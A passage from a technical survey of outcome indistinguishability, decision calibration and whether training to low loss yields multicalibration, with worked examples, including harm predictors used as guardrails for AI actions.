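Suppose the answer is certainly yes for half of all cases and certainly no for the other half, but no efficient algorithm can tell the halves apart. For instance, the answer might be one bit of an encrypted version of x, with a key that nobody has. Dwork and colleagues point out that a predictor that gives a probability of one half for every case then satisfies OI.

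We can check this with the formula for the advantage. Since p*(x) − p(x) is +1/2 on the yes half and −1/2 on the no half, the advantage of A is

¼ · | E[ δ(x) | yes half ] − E[ δ(x) | no half ] |.

Suppose no efficient algorithm's rate of returning 1 differs between the two halves by more than η. Then the difference between the two averages is at most 2η, and the advantage is at most η/2. Querying the predictor doesn't help, because it gives the same answer to every input, and neither does reading its code, which contains nothing else. So the predictor passes at all four levels, although each of its predictions is off by 0.5 and somebody with the key would get every answer right.

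One can read this in favour of the standard: no efficient predictor could do noticeably better, so it would be unreasonable to ask for more, and "50%" fairly describes what a limited observer can know. But Dwork and colleagues also acknowledge that one can learn "an *incorrect* model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection". Tests on every possible subset of cases would determine p*, so a predictor can pass and still be wrong only because the standard leaves out tests that take too much computation to run.

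A tester can have far more computing power than a predictor and still fail to expose it. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan had shown that a predictor somewhat larger than the distinguishers can always pass. Dwork and Tankala prove that for any yes/no function there is also some size s at which a predictor with at most s gates passes against distinguishers of size s¹⁰⁰, with an advantage of at most 0.1. They call such predictors supersimulators, as does *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), which replaces their paper. If the larger distinguishers succeed, one can use them to build a larger and noticeably more accurate predictor. That can happen only a limited number of times, so at some size the larger distinguishers must fail. This size depends on the function and may be enormous, since the upper bound for n-bit cases is n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰. The theorem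 has no direct bearing on a real audit.

Passing a safety standard based on OI therefore shows only that the tests found no fault in the predictor. Suppose that half of the software packages an AI system proposes to install contain a back door, so well hidden that no efficient program can find it. A world model that gives each package a 50% chance of harm satisfies OI, but a guardrail can't use it to tell safe packages from harmful ones because every package gets the same prediction. In this case the available evidence is inadequate, and the predictor needs more information about each package, such as its source or who wrote it. Dwork and colleagues note that one can add such information later and continue correcting the existing predictor.

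A predictor can also pass for a less excusable reason, which is that the tests were too few or the tolerance too loose. As with multicalibration, a world model that gives every action a zero probability of harm can pass if harm is rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, it passes at ε = 0.01. The definition gives a distinguisher only one case at a time, but an observer who watches 5,000 actions will see at least one harm with a probability above 99%, while the simulated history contains none. Dwork and colleagues show that, for distinguishers with query access, limiting the advantage to ε/m on single cases keeps it below ε on m cases at once. By that bound, keeping the advantage below 0.05 for an observer of 5,000 actions would require a single-case tolerance of 0.00001.

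### Outcomes other than yes or no

A world model has to predict more than yes/no outcomes. It might predict how much money an action will lose, which files will change or what a person will reply. A single number p(x) determines the whole distribution of a yes/no outcome, which makes it clear how to simulate one, but it doesn't determine the distribution of these other outcomes. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines several versions of OI.

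In generative OI, the most demanding version, the model gives a full probability distribution over outcomes for every case, and the distinguishers can inspect that distribution. The learning algorithm starts from a default distribution. Whenever a distinguisher succeeds, the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of the outcomes on which that distinguisher returns 1 and rescales the rest. This takes only a moderate amount of data but can take a lot of computation, since rescaling requires summing probabilities over every possible outcome.

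Predicting only the parameters of a standard family, such as the normal distribution, takes less computation. But if the family is wrong, there may be no parameters that pass the tests. Suppose an action usually costs nothing but has a 1% chance of losing $100 million. The mean loss is $1 million and the standard deviation is about $10 million. A normal distribution with these values gives a 46% chance of a negative loss, although the loss is never negative, so a test for negative losses has an advantage of 0.46. It also puts the chance of losing more than $50 million below one in a million, when the true chance is 1%.

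The model can instead predict a few statistics, such as the mean and variance, and leave the rest of the distribution unspecified. Existential OI requires that at least one full model with those statistics pass all the tests. Oblivious OI is weaker. It uses only tests whose probability of returning 1 depends on the outcome's distribution solely through the predicted statistics. For suitable statistics, it is equivalent to a form of multicalibration. In the example, a correct mean and variance would pass, but we couldn't tell from them how likely the $100 million loss is.

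Variance also poses its own problem, because a group's variance isn't the average of its members' variances. If one action is certain to have an outcome of 0 and another is certain to have an outcome of 1, each has a variance of zero, but the pair has a variance of 0.25. Dwork and colleagues show that a model can predict zero variance for every case and still pass existential OI if the tests don't also receive the predicted mean. As with the encrypted answers, the tests can't rule out that every outcome was fixed in advance. A world model could therefore report complete certainty about every action and still pass, unless the tests compare cases with similar predicted means.

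The newest work achieves some of these guarantees with much less computation. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an efficient method for outcomes with many categories or dimensions, and for infinite classes of tests. The method makes predictions one at a time, for a sequence that may follow any pattern, and the average gap that a test can find shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T predictions. It chooses each distribution so that the errors the tests measure will cancel whatever the outcome, rather than trying to guess what will happen.

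One of their examples is next-token prediction (a token is a word or part of a word), with tests that are linear functions of a fixed numerical summary of the preceding text. If the summary and the test both have a norm of at most 1, their bound guarantees an average gap below 0.01 after 160,000 tokens, which is very little text. (For language models, *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues that minimising log loss under a size limit already gives indistinguishability from the training text, for tests that examine the next k tokens.) Another example is daily rainfall in all 50 American states, with tests that check each state's mean and the correlations between states. On similar assumptions, the same precision takes 480,000 days, or about 1,300 years. The bound is a worst case, but it shows how much the guarantee depends on having many outcomes.

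Farina and Perdomo say that their guarantee doesn't make the model statistically close to the truth, and the rainfall example shows how far apart the two can be. Each day's distribution puts all of its probability on just 51 possible patterns of rain. The actual rainfall is almost never one of them, but the tests miss this because they examine only means and correlations. A world model could pass such tests while giving no probability to the disaster that matters. The simplest protection is to turn the disaster into a yes/no question, such as whether the loss will exceed $50 million, and directly test the model's probability for it.

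## Decision calibration for the choices users face

A test can detect errors in a predictor that would never matter to its users. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) therefore built their tests from users' decisions. Their standard, decision calibration, is a form of outcome indistinguishability in which each distinguisher is a user who compares her expected loss with her actual loss.

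### Errors that cannot change a decision

Suppose a company sells the same model to many hospitals, and the model estimates the probabilities of various skin diseases from a picture of a lesion. The hospitals offer different treatments and weigh mistakes differently, and the company trained the model on a standard loss that doesn't match any hospital's own. Each hospital wants to know whether it can act on the probabilities.

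Full calibration, also called distribution calibration, would be enough. With C possible diseases, p(x) is a list of C probabilities that add up to 1. Distribution calibration requires that, among patients who receive the same list, the diseases occur with the listed frequencies. But checking this takes data on every list the model might produce. If we round each probability to a multiple of 10%, there are 8,008 possible lists for seven diseases and about 3 × 10²³ for 1,000. The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with C.

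Most users don't need a standard this strict. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on days when the true chance is 30%, and a 30% chance on equally many days when it is 10%. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is at least 50% leaves it at home every day, as she would if she knew the true chances. She also expects the right amount of rain, because the two errors cancel. But someone who carries an umbrella at 20% or more makes the wrong choice every day. If carrying it on a dry day means a loss of 0.2 and getting wet means a loss of 0.8, he expects to lose 0.11 a day on average but actually loses 0.21.

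### The definition and its two consequences

Let ℓ(y, a) be the loss from action a when the outcome is y, and let L be a class of such losses. A decision rule δ turns a prediction into an action, and δ_ℓ is the best response for the loss ℓ. As before, ỹ is an outcome simulated from p(x). The predictor is decision calibrated for L if

E[ ℓ(ỹ, δ(p(x))) ] = E[ ℓ(y, δ(p(x))) ]

for every ℓ in L and every δ that is the best response for some loss in L with the same actions.

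A user can compute the left-hand side from the predictions alone, and the right-hand side is her true average loss. So if she follows her own best response, she knows her average loss in advance. This is useful to a hospital that learns its patients' outcomes late or never.

She also has no regret within the chosen class. Let δ′ be the best response for any other loss in L. Then

true loss of δ_ℓ = simulated loss of δ_ℓ ≤ simulated loss of δ′ = true loss of δ′.

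The inequality holds because δ_ℓ is the best response to the simulated outcomes. The last equality requires testing each loss with other users' decision rules as well as its own. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, contrast this with a weaker condition called decision OI, which tests each loss only with its own best response. Decision OI lets the user know her loss in advance, but it is not enough for this proof that she has no regret.

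*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that if a predictor passes the decision calibration tests for a user's problem, she gets the best worst-case result by best responding to its predictions. The worst case is taken over every truth compatible with what she knows about the predictor, so even a cautious user doesn't need to hedge. If the predictor passes the tests for several problems, the same result holds for the users facing each of them.

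### Older standards as special cases

Zhao and colleagues prove that three established standards for predictions over many classes are decision calibration for particular sets of losses.

| Standard | What it requires | Equivalent set of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | When the most likely class has probability v, it is correct a fraction v of the time | Name a class or say "I don't know" |
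| Classwise calibration | The probabilities for each class are calibrated separately | Declare a given class present, declare it absent, or abstain |
| Distribution calibration | Among cases with the same list of probabilities, the classes occur with those frequencies | Every possible decision |

In the "I don't know" decision, a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a loss of β, which is between 0 and 1. A user minimizes expected loss by answering when the top probability is above 1 − β, so a user with β = 0.1 answers only when the model is more than 90% confident. Decision calibration for every β requires average confidence to match accuracy over the cases above each cutoff. The two must then also match over the cases between any two cutoffs, however close, so they must match at each confidence level, which is confidence calibration.

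The equivalence also shows that confidence calibration offers little to other users. If a model gives a lesion a 70% chance of being a harmless mole and a 25% chance of being melanoma, confidence calibration checks only the 70%. A doctor deciding whether to operate needs the 25% to be reliable.

### Users with a limited number of actions

Distribution calibration is so demanding partly because it covers every possible decision, including choices among exponentially many actions. Zhao and colleagues instead consider all losses with at most K actions. K is 2 for a hospital deciding whether to treat a patient, or for a guardrail that either allows or blocks an action.

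If the prediction is the list q, the expected loss of action a is the sum of q_c · ℓ(c, a) over all classes c. This is linear in q, so each decision rule divides the space of predictions into K regions, one for each action, with flat boundaries. For yes/no outcomes the regions are intervals. For three classes the space is a triangle divided by straight lines. A user takes the same action throughout a region, so only the average error there affects her average loss.

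Write y as a list with a 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. Zhao and colleagues prove that a predictor is decision calibrated for K actions with tolerance ε exactly when, for every such division into regions R₁, …, R_K,

Σₐ ‖ E[ (p(x) − y) · 1(p(x) in Rₐ) ] ‖ ≤ ε.

Here 1( ) equals 1 if the condition in parentheses holds and 0 otherwise, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The scale of ε assumes that each action's list of losses has length at most 1.

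Decision calibration is easier to achieve than distribution calibration only if it allows a small tolerance ε. Large errors at rarely used predictions can then remain if they add up to little in every region. With ε = 0, the condition is as strict as distribution calibration even for two actions, because errors that average to zero on both sides of every flat boundary must average to zero at every prediction.

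For any one user, nothing important is lost by requiring decision calibration instead of distribution calibration. A user with K actions divides the possible predictions into K regions, one for each action. Replacing each prediction of an exactly decision calibrated predictor with the average prediction in its region gives a distribution calibrated predictor with at most K different predictions. The user's actions stay the same because each region is convex and so contains the average of its points.

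To correct an existing predictor, the algorithm repeats two steps until the condition holds.

1. Find the division into K regions with the largest total error.
2. In each region, shift every prediction by the average error there, and adjust the result if it is no longer a valid list of probabilities.

The algorithm stops after O(K/ε²) rounds because, as with multicalibration, each round lowers squared error. This also prevents it from achieving calibration by making the predictions useless. For example, predicting the overall class frequencies for every case is perfectly decision calibrated but usually has a high squared error. With N labelled cases, one can estimate the total error to within about K^(3/2) · C/√N, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the number of cases needed grows polynomially rather than exponentially with C.

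Finding the worst division is computationally hard. Zhao and colleagues replace the sharp boundaries with soft ones, so that a prediction near a boundary belongs partly to both regions, and search for the worst division by gradient descent. Soft boundaries can come arbitrarily close to sharp ones, so a predictor that passes the soft test for every division also passes the original test. But gradient descent may miss the worst division, which can make a predictor that fails the test appear to pass.

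### Experiments with image classifiers in 2021

Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on HAM10000, a set of skin lesion images in seven classes, using a neural network with about 90% accuracy. For a realistic choice of whether to treat, the true loss was generally much greater than the loss the hospital would have expected from the predictions. After correction, the two losses were almost equal.

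Another experiment used 500 random loss functions, each with three actions, and measured the gap between expected and true loss. The correction reduced both the average and the worst gap more than two existing methods, temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration, did. It converged in about five rounds. Decisions improved only slightly, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. With five actions, the correction began to overfit sooner.

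The second test used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 10 to 1,000 classes. The researchers corrected pretrained networks on 40,000 images and tested them on another 10,000. The gap shrank even with 1,000 classes, but the benefit was smaller, the correction took more rounds, and overfitting was more likely. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points on average. Dirichlet calibration worked with 10 classes but did far worse with 1,000.

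These results are stronger evidence that users can learn their losses in advance than that they will decide better. The networks are also old, and random losses are a weak substitute for real ones. A hospital's losses have a pattern, since missing a malignant lesion is much worse than treating a harmless one, and its worst errors may be concentrated in a few rare diseases.

### An average over all cases

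Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee applies to average loss over a population. A company can offer this guarantee to a hospital that treats many patients, but the hospital can't offer it to an individual patient. They add that misusing the result could lead to unjustified claims about how trustworthy a prediction is.

Their decision rules also depend on the case only through p(x). The predictor that gives all 1,000 questions a 20% chance is therefore decision calibrated for every class of losses, even though some users would lose less if they could tell the 35% questions from the 5% ones. The guarantee does not cover a doctor who considers a patient's age as well as the model's output.

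Zhao and colleagues suggest combining decision calibration with multicalibration and letting the losses and decision rules depend on the input x. They expect this to be much harder for complex inputs such as medical images, where one would have to restrict how the loss can depend on the image. Decision calibration is easier to achieve than multicalibration partly because its losses and rules don't depend on x.

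### What miscalibration costs an unknown user

Later work returns to yes/no outcomes and examines how much any user could lose by trusting a forecaster. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) use a bet to show that checking the forecaster on one standard score isn't enough. Suppose half of a long series of events turn out yes. A forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, whether the outcome is yes or no. Her average squared error is 0.2, lower than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%.

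Now suppose a user must bet on every event. A bet on yes wins 0.9 if the event happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. A bet on no wins 0.1 if the event doesn't happen and loses 0.9 if it does. Betting on yes is best whenever the event's chance is at least 10%. With a constant forecast of 50%, the user always bets on yes and gains 0.4 per event on average. If he trusts the forecaster with the better score, he gains only 0.3, because each mistaken bet on no loses 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for every bounded proper loss, a forecaster can match the constant forecast on that loss while some user does substantially worse by trusting her.

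U-calibration error is the largest regret over all bounded proper losses, compared with always forecasting the overall frequency. This covers every user with bounded payoffs, because the loss of a user who best-responds to a forecast is a proper loss. Checking only V-shaped losses, which correspond to users who choose between two actions at a single threshold, gives the error to within a factor of two. When forecasts are made one at a time over T rounds, a forecaster can keep total U-calibration error to the order of √T whatever the outcomes, but no method can guarantee a total calibration error below the order of T^0.528.

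However, this benchmark is rather low. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, consider a forecaster who says 25% for events that never happen and 75% for equally many events that always do. No user would be better off with a constant forecast of 50%, so the U-calibration error is zero. But the user with the bet above still bets on yes at 25% and loses 0.1 each time. If he knew that events forecast at 25% never happen, he would bet on no and win 0.1.

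Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) measures this missed gain as the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain if we replaced each forecast with the frequency observed at that forecast. Hu and Wu illustrate it with forecasts of 40% and 60%, used equally often, when it rains on 20% and 80% of those days respectively. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. Someone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or more loses nothing, because she would act the same way after recalibration. But someone who carries one at 39% or more takes it on the 40% days, when he would leave it at home if he knew the true frequency was 20%. If carrying it on a dry day means a loss of 0.39 and getting wet a loss of 0.61, his average loss is 0.095 a day higher than it would be with recalibrated forecasts.

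The first user still misjudges her loss. If every wrong choice means a loss of 1, she expects to lose 0.4 a day but loses only 0.2. Decision calibration for her loss rules out this gap, while CDL measures only what users could gain by acting differently.

Hu and Wu prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE.

CDL can be much smaller than ECE. Suppose a forecaster uses 100 evenly spaced values equally often, and each is off by 0.01. The ECE is then 0.01. A user who changes her action at one threshold makes a mistake only at the one or two forecast values next to it. Those values come up about 1% of the time, and each mistake reduces her payoff by at most about 0.01, so her average loss is on the order of 0.0001. Hu and Wu use this gap to design a forecasting method with an average CDL of order log T/√T, which is lower than any method can guarantee for ECE.

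### Estimating the cost from a sample

Checking whether an existing predictor has a low CDL is a separate problem from achieving one. Suppose a perfectly calibrated predictor spreads its predictions between 1/3 and 2/3, so that no two in a sample are the same. Each prediction then occurs with a single outcome, 0 or 1, and a user who has seen the sample could treat the prediction as revealing that outcome. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the CDL computed on the sample is at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true value is zero.

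One remedy is to limit how users may reinterpret the predictions. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that the required sample size depends on how many yes/no patterns the reinterpretations can produce when each new value is recorded only as above one half or not. If the reinterpretations must be increasing, so that a higher prediction always means a probability at least as high, there are few patterns and estimation is easy. No finite sample is enough for the class of smooth reinterpretations, whose slope is at most 1, because a smooth function can cross one half any number of times in tiny waves, and a user with a threshold there changes her action at every crossing.

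If reinterpretations must be increasing, a simple, old algorithm called Pool Adjacent Violators can also repair the predictions. It starts with the outcome observed at each prediction and merges neighbours until the values increase. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the repaired predictions are nearly as good as the best increasing reinterpretation for every bounded proper loss at once. Their proof supports a method that practitioners already use, though the method won't help if, for example, a model's 60% predictions come true less often than its 40% predictions for a reason that merging them would hide.

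Bairaktari and colleagues allow every reinterpretation but change how users respond. Their measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, assumes that users randomly round each prediction up or down to a multiple of 1/m, keeping the average unchanged, and then take the best action for the rounded value. If the measure is at most α, a user who rounds to a suitable grid has regret at most 4α. For a calibrated predictor, the estimation error with T samples is of order log T/√T, compared with T^(−1/3) for the best earlier measures with the same guarantee. Ignoring constants, the new rate is better only above about 25 million samples, but in their experiments the measure had the smallest variance in most settings. The assumption seems reasonable because a user can choose to round, whereas she can't verify that a predictor's errors follow an increasing pattern.

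None of these measures is meant for choosing between two predictors. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) describes a forecaster who correctly says 0% or 100% on 99% of days. On the other days, she says 49% when the true chance is 51%, and 51% when it is 49%. She is slightly miscalibrated, but every user does at least as well with her as with a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 50%. As an alternative, the paper proposes the informativeness gap, the largest advantage one predictor has over another across all suitably scaled decision problems.

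### Losses that are not linear in the outcome

The results on K actions require expected loss to be linear in the prediction. This always holds when the prediction gives a probability for every class, but not when it is an average, such as the mean return on an investment. An investor who considers losing twice as much money more than twice as bad can't calculate her expected loss from the mean return alone. Tang and colleagues handle such losses by having the model predict the averages of m features of the outcome, chosen so that the loss is linear in them. The return and its square are enough to capture the mean and variance of a single return, but richer classes of losses can need exponentially or even infinitely many features.

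If users best-respond exactly, merely verifying decision calibration provably takes at least on the order of √m samples. A slight change in the predictions can switch a user's action, so her decision boundary can pick out a set of errors that is hard to distinguish from noise. The bound obstructs algorithms that look for errors and correct them, but decision calibration is still possible, since a constant predictor always achieves it.

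The number of samples no longer depends on m if users respond smoothly, choosing action a with probability proportional to exp(−β · predicted loss of a). With β = 10 and two actions whose predicted losses are 0.30 and 0.32, the user picks the one with the lower predicted loss 55% of the time. If the losses are 0.30 and 0.60, this rises to 95%. Tang and colleagues then need a number of samples polynomial in the number of actions and 1/ε, and their correction doesn't increase squared error. By their analysis, halving ε takes about 16 times as much data, compared with 64 times for a finite-sample version of Zhao and colleagues' algorithm.

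Economists often model human choice with the smooth response, but a user who follows it as a rule will sometimes take an action with a higher predicted loss. In the second example, the user does this one time in twenty, with twice the predicted loss. A larger β makes this rarer but brings back the sharp boundary that made verification difficult.

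## The case that training to low loss is enough

A builder who trains a large network on squared error or log loss may doubt that it needs to meet any further standard. Both losses are proper, so correcting the network's errors on an identifiable group lowers its loss. A network that already has a very low loss should therefore have few such errors left. On this view, good training will correct multicalibration failures because doing so lowers the loss, even if no one specifies the groups.

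Many practitioners believe that training to low loss is enough for ordinary calibration. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, claims that logistic regression returns well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimizes log loss. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) cite this claim in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* and show that it is false in general.

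### When the family of models is too weak

Their counterexample has a single input x. Half of the cases are no, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are yes, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of yes is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression has to fit one smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. The curve with the lowest log loss gives a probability of about 80% at x = 0.95, where only half of the cases are yes, and about 85% at x = 1.2, where all of them are. Logistic regression could also predict 50% for every x, which is perfectly calibrated, but minimizing log loss selects the miscalibrated curve because its loss is lower.

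Adjusting the outputs would lower the loss further, but the result would no longer be a logistic curve. Linear models in general have this problem. Minimizing a proper loss over weighted sums of fixed features gives multiaccuracy on those features, because no change in a feature's weight can lower the loss. It doesn't give multicalibration, because such a model can't correct cases differently depending on their predictions.

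A family that contains the true probabilities p* avoids the problem, since minimizing the loss then leads to p*. But nobody expects a real network to represent p* exactly. The interesting case is between these extremes, when the family is rich but still can't come close to p*.

### How a violation yields a better network

In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok and colleagues answer this for networks of a given size. Their predictors are networks with n nodes, each computing ReLU(z) = max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the node's inputs plus a constant. The auditor functions c(x, p(x)) are all functions with values between −1 and 1 that a k-node network can compute. Let L(p) be the expected squared error of p, and let OPT(n) be the lowest expected squared error that n-node networks can reach.

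The theorem holds for every k and every α > 0. For all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes n, every n-node network with

L(p) ≤ OPT(n) + ε

is multicalibrated for the k-node auditors with tolerance √(α + ε). The network may still be far from p*.

The proof starts from a network p with n nodes and an auditor c that finds an error of β = E[ c(x, p(x)) · (y − p(x)) ].

1. The correction step for multicalibration, which adds β · c to the predictions and cuts them off at 0 and 1, gives a predictor p′ with L(p′) ≤ L(p) − β².
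2. This p′ is also a network. It needs n nodes to compute p, k nodes to compute c, and two more for the cutting off, since ReLU(z − ReLU(z − 1)) returns z, limited to the range from 0 to 1. So p′ has n + k + 2 nodes, and OPT(n + k + 2) ≤ L(p) − β².
3. By assumption L(p) ≤ OPT(n) + ε. Combining the two inequalities gives β² ≤ OPT(n) − OPT(n + k + 2) + ε.
4. If k + 2 extra nodes lower the best possible loss by at most α, then |β| ≤ √(α + ε). This is true of every auditor c in the class, so p is multicalibrated.

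At most (k + 2)/α sizes are exceptional, meaning that k + 2 extra nodes lower the best loss by more than α. OPT(n) lies between 0 and 1, and it never rises with n because a larger network can copy a smaller one and leave the extra nodes idle. Along any sequence of sizes spaced k + 2 apart, the drops in OPT therefore add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α drops can exceed α. Every size belongs to one of k + 2 such sequences, one for each possible starting point, which gives the bound of (k + 2)/α.

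The proof is short, but the result wasn't obvious. All earlier multicalibration algorithms relied on explicit corrections. Researchers also knew that a multicalibrated predictor supports good decisions under many different losses, and it seems surprising that minimizing just one loss could produce such a predictor.

### How many sizes are exceptional

Suppose the auditors have k = 100 nodes and the network reaches the best loss for its size, so ε = 0. A tolerance of 0.1 requires α = 0.01, which leaves up to 102/0.01 = 10,200 exceptional sizes. A tolerance of 0.01 requires α = 0.0001, which leaves up to 1.02 million. Błasiok and colleagues extend the theorem to other proper losses. For log loss, the number of exceptions is at most (ln 2) · (k + 1)/α and the tolerance is √((α + ε)/2), so the same tolerance leaves somewhat fewer exceptions.

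| Tolerance | Exceptional sizes, squared error | Exceptional sizes, log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,200 | 3,500 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 million | 350,000 |
| 0.0005 | 408 million | 140 million |

The last row is the tolerance needed to keep the average error below 0.05 in a group that holds 1% of cases.

These are upper limits on the number of exceptions among infinitely many sizes. If a builder picks a size at random between 1 and 100 million, the chance that it is exceptional at a tolerance of 0.01 is at most about 1%. But the theorem gives no guarantee for a particular network with 10,000 nodes, even at a tolerance of 0.1, because every size up to 10,000 could be exceptional.

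This can really happen with a simpler kind of predictor that can read only n bits of the input. Suppose each case consists of 1,003 random bits, and the answer is yes if most of them are 1. An auditor who takes a majority vote among 99 bits that the predictor doesn't read will find an error of more than 0.1. So every predictor that reads 904 bits or fewer fails at a tolerance of 0.1, however well it is trained. Błasiok and colleagues use this example to show that for such predictors the bound on exceptional sizes is right up to a constant factor. They don't know whether the bound is also right for neural networks, but a better one would have to use some property of networks that their proof doesn't use.

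### Removing the exceptions by penalizing size

The exceptions arise because the builder fixes n in advance, possibly at a size where slightly more nodes would help a lot. A builder who lets training choose the size can avoid this by minimizing

L(p) + α · n/(k + 2)

over networks of all sizes. Adding k + 2 nodes now costs exactly α. If p minimizes this sum up to an error of ε, then no network with k + 2 more nodes can have a squared error more than α + ε below that of p, because it would otherwise have been the better choice. By the first two steps of the proof, every auditor's β² is then at most α + ε, without exceptions.

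The penalty also limits the size of the network. A network with more than (k + 2)/α nodes would have a penalty above 1, which is more than any possible reduction in squared error. With k = 100 and a tolerance of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.0001 per node, and the chosen network has at most 10,200 nodes. Błasiok and colleagues suggest reading the penalty as the economic cost of running a larger model. Developers do weigh size against loss, but they don't search over all networks of every size.

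### Local optimality and smooth calibration

Nobody knows OPT(n) for a realistic network, so nobody can check whether a trained network comes within ε of it. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok and colleagues replace this condition with a weaker one that is easier to test. It requires only that no simple adjustment of the outputs would lower the loss much.

For arbitrary adjustments the connection is exact. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function of its output has a lower expected loss, for any strictly proper loss (one that only the true probability minimizes). But a network can't easily represent an adjustment that jumps wildly between neighbouring predictions. They therefore allow only adjustments that replace p(x) by p(x) + η(p(x)), where η changes by no more than the prediction does and the result stays between 0 and 1. The post-processing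 gap, written pGap, is the most that such an adjustment can lower the squared error. The matching measure of calibration is the smooth calibration error,

smCE(p) = the largest value of E[ η(p(x)) · (y − p(x)) ],

taken over functions η with values between −1 and 1 that satisfy the same limit on how fast they change. The two measures bound each other:

smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 · smCE.

The left inequality follows from the same correction step, with η as the auditor function. The right inequality holds because the adjustment lowers squared error by 2 · E[ η·(y − p) ] − E[ η² ], which is at most twice the smooth calibration error.

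Two earlier examples fall near the ends of this range. A model that answers 0.3 to all 1,000 questions when 20% turn out yes has a smooth calibration error of 0.1, and adjusting it lowers squared error by 0.01, the square of 0.1. The predictor that gives 0.499 to questions whose answer is certain to be no and 0.501 to those certain to be yes has an expected calibration error of 0.499, but its smooth calibration error is only about 0.0005 and its gap is about 0.001.

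Logistic regression went wrong because it wasn't locally optimal. A smooth adjustment of its outputs would lower the log loss, but no model in the family can produce the adjusted curve. A deep network can represent the adjustment with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest this is one reason modern networks are often calibrated, since developers would probably have added a layer if it noticeably improved a leading model. The researchers also conjecture that gradient descent, which trains a network by many small changes to its weights, would find such a simple improvement before training ends, but they stress that this is speculative.

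Some earlier image classifiers may have been badly calibrated because they memorized small training sets. This made them locally optimal for the training examples but not for new ones, and calibration requires local optimality on new cases.

But local optimality in this form guarantees only ordinary calibration. The predictor that gives all 1,000 questions a 20% chance still passes. An extension covers multicalibration by letting the adjustment depend on x as well. This suggests testing a predictor by training a small network on x and p(x) to improve the predictions, then checking whether the loss falls on held-out data. If the loss falls, the predictor isn't multicalibrated, but a failure to reduce the loss is inconclusive because the small network may have missed a possible improvement.

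### From the best network to a trained one

Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks". The theorem describes what networks can represent, and it assumes unlimited data and computing power, an assumption they call highly unrealistic.

The gap between the best network and the one that training finds can be very large. If the answers are encrypted, as in the earlier example, a small network with the key built into its weights could compute them all. That network is one of the k-node auditors if k is large enough, so at any size that isn't exceptional, the best network must predict nearly all the answers correctly. But if the encryption is secure, no feasible amount of training will find such a network. Real outcomes are presumably not this hard to learn, and gradient descent often works much better than worst-case theory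 suggests. Still, the claim that training finds all the improvements that matter is empirical, and the theorem doesn't support it.

With limited data, a network can also have a low loss on its training examples but not on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues say that standard bounds could extend their theorem to finite samples, but are too loose to explain how well networks do in practice. They think their result is more relevant to models that see each training example only once, as most large language models do, because the training loss then estimates the loss on new cases.

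There are sharper results for simpler models, though only for ordinary calibration. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, study training with a standard penalty λ on the squared size of the learned function. With n training examples, the smooth calibration error on new cases is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

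√(λ + optimization error) + 6 · (complexity of the family) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The optimization error is how far the penalized loss remains above its minimum after training. Because of the square root, an optimization error of 0.01 can mean a calibration error of 0.1. The bound also requires that an adjusted predictor still belong to the family. Fujisawa and Futami prove that this holds for one common type of kernel model (which predicts from similarity to past examples) with a single input, but not with several. For several inputs, they can prove only a weaker bound. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, derive conditions under which boosted trees and two-layer networks are both accurate and calibrated.

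Even with good optimization and plenty of data, fixing an error may barely lower the loss. None of these papers discusses guardrails, but we can apply the argument to the type of action that makes up 1% of proposals and causes serious harm one time in 1,000. If a world model puts the chance of harm at one in 10,000, correcting it lowers the overall squared error by only 0.000000008. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes about rare events more heavily. For this type of action, the mistake raises squared error by less than 0.1% but log loss by about 18%, which is a good reason to train a harm predictor on log loss. Averaged over all cases, however, correcting the mistake lowers log loss by only about 0.000014, which a developer watching the total loss would hardly notice.

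Błasiok and colleagues recommend that builders who know which groups matter look beyond the loss, for example by collecting more data on those groups or adding more informative inputs. They also point out that checking for multicalibration never conflicts with lowering the loss. The theorem therefore supports running the check more than it supports skipping it.

### Later training on other objectives

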